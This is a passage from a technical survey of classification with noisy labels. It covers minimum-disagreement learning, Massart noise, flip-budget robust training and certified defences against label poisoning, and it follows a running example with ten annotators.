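The experiment suited FA-DPO unusually well. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a logistic model based on the kinds of features that FA-DPO uses. They flipped every pair for which the model's output exceeded 0.8, so the features determined exactly which pairs were wrong. However, they restricted FA-DPO to features based on length so that its model would not match the true one perfectly. A method that can learn such a rule can reverse the wrong labels and lose almost no accuracy, which would explain why FA-DPO's accuracy barely changed between 20% and 40% noise. The test violated robust DPO's main condition, that the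 risk of a flip does not depend on features.

It is not always possible to tell a flipped label from an unusual preference using the data alone. The expression inside the logarithm stays the same if p becomes 1 − p and qₓ becomes 1 − qₓ, so a topic on which annotators reversed every choice looks the same as one on which people really prefer the other answers. To tell them apart, FA-DPO has to rely on the limited form of its flip model and on what the language model has already learned. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are already accurate. In an ablation on HH_Golden with 20% of pairs flipped, training the flip model first raised test accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

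For the ten annotators, the most useful feature would be the annotator's identity, which FA-DPO does not use. If the coordinator assigned the examples at random, a flip model with this feature could help detect a person whose labels contradict everyone else's on similar inputs. This would not work if each annotator labelled a separate topic, because there would be no other labels for comparison.

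## Choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements

Loss correction needs a noise rate, and with many losses a wrong rate can change which classifier training selects. Choosing the classifier that contradicts the fewest labels does not require the rate. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that this method works under random classification noise. The noise rate then matters only for deciding how many examples to collect.

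### Random flips preserve the ranking

A classifier with a true error rate of r can contradict a label in two ways. It may be wrong about the input while the label is right, which has probability r(1 − q), or it may be right while the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)q. Its expected rate of disagreement is the sum of these,

q + (1 − 2q)r.

Because 1 − 2q is positive, a classifier with fewer true errors also has fewer expected disagreements. At q = 10%, classifiers with error rates of 0%, 5% and 20% disagree with 10%, 14% and 26% of the labels on average. At q = 40%, the figures are 40%, 41% and 44%. The order stays the same, but the differences shrink, so detecting them takes more data.

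The identity applies to the 0–1 loss but not to the losses that training algorithms usually minimise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* cites a proof by Long and Servedio that training a linear classifier with a convex loss can give results close to random guessing, even when every label has the same chance of being flipped.

### How many examples are enough

Angluin and Laird's goal is a classifier whose true error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerated error rate, not the failure probability of a chance constraint. They assume that one of the available classifiers is perfect. Let |H| be the number of available classifiers and q_b an upper bound on q that is itself below one half. In the version that Diochnos gives, the number of examples that suffices is

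2 ln(2|H|/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2q_b)²].

In the proof, a classifier is bad if its true error rate is ε or more. The perfect classifier has an expected disagreement rate of q, and a bad one has at least q + ε(1 − 2q). If every classifier's observed rate differs from its expected rate by less than half the gap between these two values, ε(1 − 2q)/2, no bad classifier can have the fewest disagreements. With m examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a given classifier's rate differs by this much or more to 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2q)²/2). These bounds add up to at most δ over all |H| classifiers when m is as large as the formula requires. For infinite families of classifiers, the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, replaces ln|H|.

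The formula asks for far more data than necessary, because it estimates every classifier's disagreement rate separately. We can instead compare each bad classifier directly with the perfect one. Where the two make the same prediction, a label adds equally to both counts. Where they differ, a right label counts against the bad classifier and a wrong label counts against the perfect one. The bad classifier's count minus the perfect classifier's count is therefore

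(right labels where they differ) − (wrong labels where they differ).

This holds for any pattern of errors. The perfect classifier has the lower count exactly when most labels are right on the examples where the two differ. For independent flips, a Chernoff bound (another standard tail bound) then shows that

ln(|H|/δ) / [ε(1 − 2√(q_b(1 − q_b)))]

examples are enough. The table compares the two formulas for 1,000 classifiers with ε and δ both at 0.05.

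| Upper bound on the noise rate | Separate estimates | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,500 | 200 |
| 10% | 13,200 | 500 |
| 20% | 23,500 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 212,000 | 9,800 |

Without noise, 200 is also the number of examples that Angluin and Laird give for the simpler rule of choosing any classifier that agrees with every label. That rule can fail when labels may be wrong, because a single error may leave no classifier that agrees with them all. Halving ε doubles the number of examples required under direct comparison but quadruples it under the other formula. Laird found a bound with the better dependence on ε in the 1980s, and *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises it to infinite families.

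### Finding an upper bound on the noise rate

Setting q_b too high requires more examples but does not bias the choice of classifier. The user can also estimate q_b from the noisy labels, because the lowest observed disagreement rate is close to q in a large enough sample.

Angluin and Laird find q_b by guessing 1/4, then 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the remaining distance to one half each time. In round r, the user draws 2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ) new examples and stops if the lowest disagreement rate is more than 2^−(r+2) below the guess. With 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the first round takes about 360 examples and ends the search if some classifier contradicts fewer than 12.5% of the labels. The second round takes about 1,530 examples and has a threshold of 31.25%. If q is 20%, the search will almost always stop in the second round, with a q_b of 37.5%.

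Diochnos proves that when the procedure succeeds, the distance from q_b to one half is at least a quarter of the distance from q to one half. The sample size given by the first formula is therefore at most 16 times what it would be with the true rate. In the example, it rises from 23,500 to about 136,000.

A simpler method often gives a tighter bound. With 2,000 examples, the observed rates of all 1,000 classifiers are within 5.1 percentage points of their expected values with probability 95%. The lowest observed rate plus 5.1 points is then an upper bound. In the example it is about 25%, which reduces the number of examples required to about 34,000. The series of guesses is still useful when q may be so close to one half that nobody knows in advance how many examples are needed to distinguish them.

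### An adversary who can withhold flips

Under malicious classification noise, coin tosses determine which labels may be flipped, and an adversary can leave some of those labels unchanged. Robert Sloan, who introduced this model in 1988, proved that the adversary's choices cannot increase the number of examples needed.

Diochnos's proof starts with the case where the adversary makes every permitted flip. The data then have ordinary random classification noise, so with probability at least 1 − δ the perfect classifier has fewer disagreements than every bad one. The proof then restores, one at a time, the labels that the adversary actually left alone. Each restoration removes one disagreement from the perfect classifier's count. If a bad classifier makes the same prediction on that input, it also loses one and the gap between them is unchanged; otherwise it gains one and the gap widens by two.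 The perfect classifier therefore still has fewer disagreements at the end.

This argument holds whatever the adversary knows, because even an adversary who saw all the inputs and coin tosses in advance could only withhold label flips.

The theorem requires a perfect classifier among those available, whereas Angluin and Laird's identity also ranks imperfect classifiers correctly. Suppose the adversary makes every permitted flip on half of all inputs, so that 40% of their labels are wrong, and makes none on the rest. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of all inputs, all in the clean half, contradicts 5 percentage points more labels than a perfect classifier. One that is wrong on 10% of all inputs, all in the noisy half, contradicts only 2 points more. If these were the only two classifiers available, minimising disagreements would select the worse one.

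The coins must also be independent, because the proof starts by using their independence to show that the perfect classifier has the lowest count when every permitted flip happens. If a single coin controls 100 labels, that step can fail, and then the rest of the proof does not apply.

Sloan (1992), in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, withdrew an algorithm from the 1988 paper. That algorithm dealt with errors in the features, so the correction does not affect this theorem.

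An adversary who can replace inputs as well as labels is much more dangerous. Kearns and Li showed that no method can then tolerate a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, which is 4.8% for an ε of 5%. In Diochnos's version of their proof, two classifiers differ on only one input, which makes up a fraction ε of the true data. The adversary submits that input with the wrong label at every opportunity. When the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε), the input appears equally often with the right and wrong labels, so no amount of data reveals which classifier is correct.

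### When one cause spoils many labels

The ten annotators violate the independence assumption, but minimising disagreements still usually works if a coordinator assigns the examples at random. Given which annotators have swapped the classes, the wrong labels are then a random selection of the examples, unrelated to the features. The expected disagreement rate of a classifier is w + (1 − 2w)r, which is the earlier identity with the realised noise fraction w in place of q. Ranking classifiers by expected disagreement rate is therefore still correct whenever w is below one half, which has a probability of 99.8%.

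The amount of data needed also depends on w. The table uses the direct comparison, with 1,000 available classifiers and δ = 0.05. That bound still holds when the number of wrong labels is fixed and only their positions are random.

| Annotators who swap the classes | Probability | w | Examples needed for an error rate below 5% | Limit on the error rate with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% | 200 | 1.0% |
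| One | 39% | 10% | 500 | 2.5% |
| Two | 19% | 20% | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Three | 6% | 30% | 2,400 | 12% |
| Four | 1% | 40% | 9,800 | 49% |
| Five or more | 0.16% | 50% or more | No number is enough | None |

A user who knew that q was 10% and assumed independent errors would collect 500 examples. That is enough only if at most one annotator swaps the classes, and the probability of this is 74%. With 1,000 labels and independent errors at the same rate, the probability of choosing a classifier with an error rate of 5% or more is at most two in a million. If the labels come from the ten annotators instead, the upper bound on that probability is about 8%.

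More labels from the same ten people would bring that limit down towards 0.16%. Extra labels did not help to estimate a classifier's error rate, but choosing a classifier only requires w to be below one half, so w need not be known accurately. The effective sample size of ten is therefore much too pessimistic for this choice.

The lowest disagreement rate also remains a useful estimate of w, though not of q. The user needs w to choose a classifier from this data set.

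None of this holds if each annotator labels a separate topic. An annotator who swaps the labels gets every label on their topic wrong, so a family of classifiers flexible enough to treat each topic separately will learn that topic backwards. The probability that at least one topic is reversed is 65%, and more labels from the same annotators do not lower it. With such a family, the lowest disagreement rate is zero whatever w is, so it cannot be used to detect the reversed topics.

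A less flexible family of classifiers may avoid the problem. If every available classifier that reverses one topic also makes many mistakes on the others, the correct labels on those other topics can outweigh the wrong ones.

Splitting each topic among several annotators also helps. If three annotators each label a random third of a topic, most of its labels are wrong only when at least two of them swap the classes. This reduces the risk for each topic from 10% to 2.8%. With five annotators, the risk falls to 0.9%.

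### Error rates that depend on the input

The same majority condition explains what happens when some inputs are harder to label than others. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, both belonging to class +1. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and has a 60% risk of a wrong label, while the other has a 48% risk. The average noise rate, and so the share of labels that a perfect classifier contradicts, is 49.2%, just below one half. A classifier that puts the first kind in class −1 contradicts only 47.2% of the labels, even though it misclassifies a tenth of all inputs.

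Labels must therefore be right more than half the time for each kind of input, not just on average. For cases where the features do not fully determine the true class, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states a related condition, that the error rates for the two classes must add up to less than one at every input.

Massart noise meets the majority condition, because the risk of error is at most q_b for every input. Sloan's theorem covers it too, so the sample sizes above still apply. For infinite families with VC dimension d, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) quotes a sufficient sample size of order d/ε². Learning with Massart noise therefore takes a reasonable amount of data, but the noise can make the best classifier very hard to compute.

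### Finding the best classifier in a reasonable time

Checking every classifier is practical for a list of 1,000 but not for a large family. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-hard even for rules of the form "class +1 if all of these features are present", so no efficient algorithm can minimise them for every data set unless P = NP.

Their proof encodes a known hard problem, vertex cover, as a set of labelled examples. The problem is to decide whether some k points in a network touch all of its lines. Each of the n points becomes a feature. Each point has one example of class +1 that lacks only that point's feature, and each line has n + 1 copies of an example of class −1 that lacks the features of both endpoints. A rule with at most k disagreements, where k is no more than n, must classify every line's examples correctly, because getting one line wrong would add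 n + 1 disagreements. It must therefore require the feature of at least one endpoint of every line. Each required feature adds one disagreement, because the rule misclassifies the +1 example that lacks it. Finding such a rule is therefore the same as finding the k points.

The proof rules out only one method of learning these rules. Angluin and Laird's efficient algorithm tests the possible requirements one at a time. If the true rule requires a feature, every input without it belongs to class −1, so only a fraction q of those inputs have the label +1. If the rule does not require it, the fraction can be noticeably higher. The algorithm drops requirements for which the fraction is well above its estimate of q. The resulting rule may not have the fewest disagreements, but its true error rate is low with high probability.

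Researchers found efficient algorithms for learning linear classifiers with random classification noise in the 1990s, but Massart noise proved much harder. Until 2019, nobody knew of an efficient algorithm that could reach a disagreement rate of even 49% on arbitrary data when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first such algorithm, which has a disagreement rate of at most q_b + ε.

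Their algorithm trains a linear classifier with a loss of (1 − λ)|t| when its score t contradicts the label and −λ|t| when it agrees, where λ is close to q_b. (Up to a constant factor, this is the corrected form of the simple loss max(0, −yt).) If the classifier contradicts an input's label with probability e, the expected loss on that input is (e − λ)|t|. Low loss therefore requires few disagreements where |t| is large, but barely constrains the classifier where |t| is small. The algorithm finds a threshold on |t| above which the disagreement rate is at most q_b + ε, keeps the predictions for those inputs, and trains a new classifier on the rest. The result is a list of linear classifiers that apply in turn.

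The training has to be repeated because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues prove, minimising a single convex loss over all inputs can fail to do meaningfully better than guessing, even if every input is well away from the true boundary. A loss can correct for random classification noise because the effect of the errors is known, but under Massart noise that effect varies from input to input in an unknown way.

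The guarantee is much weaker than what minimising disagreements would achieve with unlimited computing time. A disagreement rate of q_b + ε allows a true error rate of up to 2q_b + ε, or slightly over 20% when q_b is 10%. The guarantee also depends on the highest risk of a wrong label, not the average. If 1% of inputs had a 10% risk and the rest had none, a perfect classifier would disagree with only 0.1% of the labels, but the guarantee would still allow disagreement with 10%.

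Algorithms can do better if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the lowest possible disagreement rate. For a fixed q_b below one half, its running time is polynomial in the number of features when the classes are reasonably balanced, but the degree of the polynomial grows as one class becomes rarer.

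Users can rarely be sure that their features are Gaussian. The algorithm in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) therefore tests the data before it returns a classifier. If the assumptions hold, the tests will probably accept the data. The algorithm is unlikely to both accept the data and return a classifier with a much higher error than necessary. The amount of data it needs grows very quickly as q_b approaches one half.

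### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

Minimising disagreements treats noisy labels as correct. In *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove that, in a worst-case sense, no other method can do much better, even when error rates depend on both the features and the true class. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a less detailed analysis.

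Their theory measures how much a label reveals about each input. Let p be the probability that an input truly belongs to class +1, and p̃ the probability that its label is +1. The relative signal strength is

(p̃ − ½) / (p − ½),

or zero if this is negative. When the features determine the true class, it equals one minus twice the risk of a wrong label, and is zero if that risk is one half or more.

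Suppose the signal strength is above κ except on a fraction u of inputs. With n examples and a family of classifiers of VC dimension V, minimising disagreements gives an expected error rate that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most u plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for every method, there is a problem of this kind where the excess error is at least u/2 plus a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n). A method with no other information can only guess the class of inputs whose labels carry no signal.

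The result assumes that the labelled examples are independent draws and that the family contains the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels. It also covers only methods that use no further information about the noise. In the earlier screening test, a patient with a 55% chance of being sick has only a 45% chance of a positive result. Minimising disagreements would classify this patient as healthy, however much data was available. Loss correction with the right noise rates would avoid this mistake.

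The theory applies to the ten annotators once the swaps have happened. With random assignment, the signal strength is 1 − 2w for every input, so u is zero as long as w is below one half. If each annotator has a separate topic, the signal is zero on the swapped topics and u equals w. In that case, more data cannot remove the error, and no other method is guaranteed to avoid it using these labels alone.

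Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of small photographs with human labelling mistakes. They took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted an ordinary linear classifier to the noisy labels. The table compares the classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled test images with that of ProMix, a leading method designed for noisy labels.

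| Training labels | Linear, DINOv2 features | Linear, features from unlabelled CIFAR images | ProMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 98.7% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 95.7% | 87.8% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 58.0% | 73.8% |

About 40% of the "worst" labels are wrong, yet the linear classifier scored only 3.5 percentage points lower than when it was trained on correct labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the labels carry no signal for at most 4% of these images. However, DINOv2's features contributed a lot to the wins over ProMix. With features learned only from the CIFAR images, the same approach did worse than ProMix on all three sets of labels.

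The experimental results also depended on keeping the classifier simple. With a smaller version of DINOv2, adjusting the whole network after fitting the linear classifier raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% when the labels were correct, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst labels. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound becomes weaker as the family of classifiers becomes more flexible.

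Ignoring the noise was not always best for a linear classifier either. On the worst labels, a classifier trained on the full DINOv2 features with a noise-resistant loss reached 96.7% accuracy, one point more than with the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-100N, the noise-resistant loss did about a point worse. Zhu and colleagues say their method needs more extensive testing. There seems to be no published rebuttal of their theory.

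## Guarding against the worst placement of a fixed number of wrong labels

Minimising disagreements works when most labels are right for every kind of input, but correlated errors can violate this condition. A flip budget limits the number of wrong labels without assuming where they are. The user picks a number Γ, assumes that at most Γ labels are wrong, and prepares for the most harmful placement of those errors.

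The assumption involves no probabilities, so if the realised noise fraction w is at most Γ/n, the guarantee holds whether the errors are independent, correlated because they come from one careless annotator, or chosen by an adversary. But the guarantee is weak because it must also cover placements that would almost never occur by chance.

### The robust support vector machine

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, applied flip budgets to support vector machines, logistic regression and decision trees. They used robust optimisation, which lists the values that the uncertain quantities might take (the uncertainty set) and picks the solution with the best worst case over that list. As before, let eᵢ be 1 if label i is wrong and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty set contains every pattern of errors with Σ eᵢ ≤ Γ, and training minimises

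max over e of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(1 − 2eᵢ)·f(xᵢ)).

The factor 1 − 2eᵢ reverses the label when eᵢ is 1. The rest is the ordinary hinge loss.

For a fixed classifier, let aᵢ be the loss on the supplied label and bᵢ the loss on the opposite one. Flipping label i adds bᵢ − aᵢ to the total loss, so the maximum comes from flipping the Γ labels with the largest increases, except any whose flip would lower the loss. The increase grows with yᵢ·f(xᵢ), so these are the labels the classifier fits most confidently. The 2012 method drops the losses on such labels, while this one replaces them with the losses on the opposite labels.

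Training has to minimise this maximum over all classifiers. Linear programming duality helps by rewriting the maximum as a minimum, so that a solver can handle both steps at once:

minimise Σ aᵢ + Γu + Σ vᵢ, where u + vᵢ ≥ bᵢ − aᵢ and no u or vᵢ is negative.

The variable u acts as a threshold, and vᵢ is the amount by which the i-th increase exceeds it. Suppose Γ is 2 and the possible increases are 5, 3, 2 and 1. The two largest add up to 8. With u = 2, the excesses are 3 and 1, and the formula gives 2 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 8. Setting u to 1 or 4 gives 9, and no value gives less than 8.

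Bertsimas and colleagues then add two binary variables per example to force aᵢ and bᵢ to equal the hinge losses exactly. This makes training a mixed-integer problem, which can take much longer to solve. On a data set of 12,960 examples, with Γ set to 10% of that number, their solver took 59 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the ordinary hinge loss. Nejati, in *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines*, describes a version that has nearly half as many binary variables and runs up to twice as fast.

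However, the problem needs no binary variables, because the worst-case loss is convex, as in the 2012 method. In the formula above, it is enough to require aᵢ and bᵢ to be at least as large as the hinge losses. Raising aᵢ above its hinge loss adds the same amount to Σ aᵢ and lowers the other terms by at most that amount, while raising bᵢ can only increase the total. Exceeding the true losses therefore cannot reduce the total, so the problem is an ordinary linear program with the same optimal value.

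Binary variables are harder to avoid when the loss itself is not convex. According to *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025), an older integer formulation of support vector machines with the 0–1 loss does not scale beyond about 100 examples.

### What training against the worst case favours

As with the 2012 method, the worst-case loss is an upper bound, here on the loss on the true labels of all training examples, provided that at most Γ labels are wrong. But the classifier with the lowest bound may not be a good one.

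The confident and timid classifiers from the discussion of the 2012 method show the problem. A fifth of the labels were wrong, and both classifiers classified every input correctly. With a budget of one fifth, the confident classifier has a worst-case average loss of 1.16 and the timid one 0.96. Training would select the timid classifier, although its average loss on the true labels is 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the confident one.

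At high noise rates, training again favours a score of 0 for every input, and this starts at a lower noise rate than with the 2012 method. With independent errors, a classifier whose scores all have the right sign and the same size s, at most 1, has an ordinary average loss of 1 − (1 − 2q)s. A budget of qn adds 2qs, which makes the total 1 − (1 − 4q)s. The total falls as s grows only if q is below one quarter. The corresponding limit for the 2012 method without τ is one third.

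The budget also does not prevent training from learning a topic with its classes swapped. Suppose one of the ten annotators has swapped the classes on a whole topic, and Γ is 100. A classifier that fits all 1,000 labels with scores of size 1 has an ordinary loss of 0 and a worst-case average of 0.2. Its loss on the true labels is also 0.2, so the bound is correct. A perfect classifier with scores of the same size has a worst-case average of 0.4, because its predictions already differ from 100 of the given labels and the worst case allows for another 100 wrong labels. Training would therefore select the first classifier, which is wrong about the topic.

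The method is even stricter for decision trees, which sort inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions and assign one class to each leaf. Bertsimas and colleagues require the majority class in every leaf to lead by at least 2Γ labels, which protects each leaf as if all Γ wrong labels might fall there. If Γ is 10% of the data, each leaf must contain at least a fifth of the examples, so the tree can have at most five leaves.

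### The experiments

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their methods on 75 data sets from the UCI repository, with up to 245,057 examples each. They trained on 60% of each data set, used 20% to choose Γ, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%, averaging over five random splits. The table counts the data sets on which the robust method was more accurate, less accurate or tied.

| Robust method | Compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
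|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, labels | Hinge loss alone | 35 | 18 | 22 |
| Logistic regression, labels | Ordinary logistic regression | 35 | 21 | 19 |
| Decision tree, labels | CART, a standard tree method | 33 | 24 | 18 |
| Support vector machine, labels and features | Hinge loss with a complexity penalty | 26 | 35 | 14 |
| Logistic regression, labels and features | Logistic regression with a complexity penalty | 32 | 33 | 10 |

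The first two rows compare the robust methods with training that has no penalty on complicated classifiers. Bertsimas and colleagues left the penalty out because it is equivalent to a form of robustness against errors in the features, but most people train with one. Compared with penalised training, the robust support vector machine did worse more often than better, and robust logistic regression performed about as well, even though both also guarded against errors in the features. A flip budget discourages large scores, as a penalty does, and this may explain much of the gain in the first two rows.

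The experiments also do not test the budget as a way of using a known noise rate. Bertsimas and colleagues added no wrong labels to the 75 data sets. They chose the budget Γ from values that included zero, based on the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, whose labels may also have been wrong.

They did add noise in a simulation with two features. Each data set had 25 examples from each of two well-separated clusters, plus ten scattered examples with random labels. Over 2,000 runs, the average error rate on new examples from the clusters was 2.40% for the label-robust support vector machine, 2.57% for the hinge loss alone and 2.64% for the hinge loss with a penalty. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 1.7%, so the label-robust machine closed about a fifth of the gap between the hinge loss alone and the best possible rate. The random labels were independent of each other,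 so the simulation did not test correlated errors.

### Logistic regression and the robust logit

Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by exactly y·f(x). To guard against up to Γ flips, label-robust logistic regression therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus the sum of the Γ largest positive values of y·f(x), which is a convex problem.

Loss correction does the reverse, subtracting a multiple of y·f(x) from the loss on every example. It relies on most labels being right where the classifier is confident, whereas a flip budget assumes the errors are exactly there.

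*Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to choices among more than two options. Transport planners use logit models, a form of logistic regression, to predict whether people will drive, walk or take a bus. Survey respondents sometimes misreport their choices, so the robust version allows up to Γ of the recorded choices to be wrong.

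Mo and colleagues prove that the robust estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they do not converge to the true parameters even with unlimited data. The estimates tend to be too small, as the penalty on large scores would suggest. They argue that this helps when the new data also contain errors, because smaller parameters make the predictions less sensitive to those errors. The robust models predicted choices more accurately than ordinary logit models on two data sets, one with two options and one with several. Like Bertsimas and colleagues' results, this improvement could come from shrinking the parameters in general.

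### Why the error can be twice the share of wrong labels

With the 0–1 loss, a flip budget does not change which classifier is best. A classifier that disagrees with D labels may be wrong on up to D + Γ training inputs, since Γ of the labels it agrees with could be wrong. The budget adds the same Γ to every classifier's count (unless the count reaches n), so the classifier with the fewest disagreements also has the fewest errors in the worst case.

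If at most qn of the n training labels are wrong and a perfect classifier is available, the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels is wrong on at most a fraction 2q of the training inputs. The perfect classifier disagrees with at most qn labels, so the selected classifier does too. On every training input where the two differ, one of them disagrees with the label, so they differ on at most 2qn inputs.

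This argument allows any dependence between the label errors. Extending it to new inputs requires the training inputs to be drawn independently, but the label errors can still depend on one another. With 1,000 classifiers to choose from and 1,000 training inputs, the chosen classifier's error rate on new inputs is at most about 7 percentage points higher than on the training inputs, with probability at least 95%.

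A limit on the number of wrong labels does not by itself allow a much better guarantee. Suppose two classifiers differ on 2qn training inputs, and the labels agree with the first on half of those inputs and with the second on the other half. Either classifier could be the true one, with exactly qn wrong labels. A method that must choose between them may be wrong on all 2qn inputs. Even if it can combine them, its mistakes under the two possibilities add up to 2qn, so it is wrong on at least qn inputs in one of them.

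Diochnos shows that an adversary can reach the factor of two in an ordinary learning problem. Each input is a list of yes-or-no features, with both values equally likely, and the class depends only on how many are yes. Inputs with the same number of yes features form a layer, and a classifier assigns one class to each layer. The classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels assigns each layer its majority label.

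To force an error rate of ε, the adversary picks layers that together hold slightly more than a fraction ε of all inputs. It flips slightly over half the labels in each chosen layer, which amounts to slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of all labels. Minimising disagreements then gets every chosen layer wrong. As the number of features grows, each layer holds a smaller share of the inputs, so the adversary can come closer to forcing an error rate of exactly twice the fraction of labels it flips. With 1,000 features, the largest layer holds 2.5% of inputs, and flipping 6.3% of the labels is always enough to force an error rate of 10%, given a large enough data set.

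Random flips at the same rate do almost no harm. In a layer with 25 labels, the adversary needs only 13 flips to create a wrong majority. If each label flips independently with probability 6.3%, the chance of 13 or more flips in that layer is less than one in a billion. Under random flips, the selected classifier's error rate tends to zero as the amount of data grows. It also tends to zero under malicious classification noise at any rate below one half, because the labels the adversary may change are chosen at random. Diochnos notes that flip budgets are also called "nasty classification noise".

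### Budgets for the ten annotators

The user has to choose a budget that is likely to cover the actual number of wrong labels. For the ten annotators, 95% confidence requires a budget of 300 wrong labels out of 1,000. The bound on the share of misclassified training inputs is then 60%, which is worse than guessing.

| How the user sets the budget | Budget | Bound on misclassified training inputs |
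|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 95% confidence | 116 | 23% |
| Ten annotators, 93% confidence | 200 | 40% |
| Ten annotators, at least 95% confidence | 300 | 60% |
| Audit of 200 of the 1,000 labels that finds 20 wrong, 95% confidence | about 140 | about 28% |

An audit of the data set at hand gives a much smaller budget because it estimates w directly.

The bound is 23% even when errors are independent, far above the limit of about 2.5% that direct comparison gave for 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 labels with 10% wrong. The gap is large because the bound also covers an adversary who flips bare majorities of labels.

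The ten annotators cause fewer misclassifications than that adversary. If each labels a separate topic, an annotator who swaps the classes gives 100 wrong labels and causes 100 inputs to be misclassified, although 51 wrong labels would have been enough to create a wrong majority. The share of misclassified inputs is then w, half the bound.

Splitting each topic among several annotators makes failures rarer, but each wrong label in a failed topic accounts for more misclassified inputs. If two of a topic's three annotators swap the classes, two thirds of its labels are wrong but a flexible classifier misclassifies the whole topic, so the share of misclassified inputs is 1.5 times the share of wrong labels. If three of five swap, the ratio is 1.67.

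### Certificates for single predictions

Unlike a bound on the overall error rate, a certificate applies to a single input. It is a proof that the prediction for that input would stay the same if any r or fewer training labels were changed. If at most r labels are wrong, the prediction is therefore the one that the same training method would have produced with correct labels. That prediction can still be wrong, because even a classifier trained on correct labels makes mistakes.

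The standard method is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021. It divides the training examples into k groups without looking at their labels, trains a separate classifier on each group, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to one group, so changing it can alter at most one vote and narrow the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most two. If a class wins by 700 votes to 200, at least 250 labels must therefore change before it loses its lead.

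Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, state this proof for data sets whose parts may depend on each other in any way, as long as changing one part cannot affect which group another part belongs to.

With k groups, the method can never certify against more than k/2 changed labels, so strong certificates need many groups, each with few examples. Gosch and colleagues cite a result for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With 1,000 groups, 50% of test predictions were both correct and certified against 392 changed labels, or 0.8% of the total. Smaller data sets have too few labels for that many groups. On Cora-ML, a network data set with seven classes, 281 groups would leave about four labels in each. Accuracy was already close to 40% with 80 groups, compared with 79% for a single classifier. Gosch and colleagues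 reduce this loss by having the classifiers generate extra labels for their own groups.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) obtain stronger certificates with fewer groups. The standard method assumes that changing a single label can alter a group's vote, which is often too pessimistic. They instead calculate how many label changes each group's classifier can withstand, then find the set of votes that would overturn the result with the fewest changes.

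A very wide neural network behaves like a kernel classifier, which makes it possible to calculate how many changed labels a prediction can withstand. With strong enough regularisation, every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. For two classes, the score of a new input x is then proportional to the sum of yᵢ·Q(xᵢ, x), where Q measures the similarity between two inputs, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. Changing a label reverses the sign of one term, so the most damaging changes are to the labels whose terms most support the prediction. Suppose the terms are 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2, which add up to 11. Reversing the 5 reduces the sum to 1, and reversing the 4 as well makes it −7, so the prediction withstands one changed label but not two. The method is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the strong regularisation can lower accuracy.

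The table shows the number of changed labels that half of the correct test predictions could withstand, for wide networks trained with a squared loss. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Data set | Few groups | Many groups |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 groups) | 173 (1,000 groups) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 groups) | 82 (1,200 groups) |

A single classifier without groups did better still in some tests. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the total.

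Certificates can cover a larger share of the labels when the task is easier. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports certificates for up to 3.5% of the training data for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. All these figures are well below common noise rates; at 10%, CIFAR-10 would have about 5,000 wrong labels. The certificates are therefore more useful against someone who tampers with a few labels than against ordinary labelling mistakes.

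A certificate that counts labels is of little use for the ten annotators. A single swap changes 100 labels, so the standard method would need at least 200 groups of five labels each.

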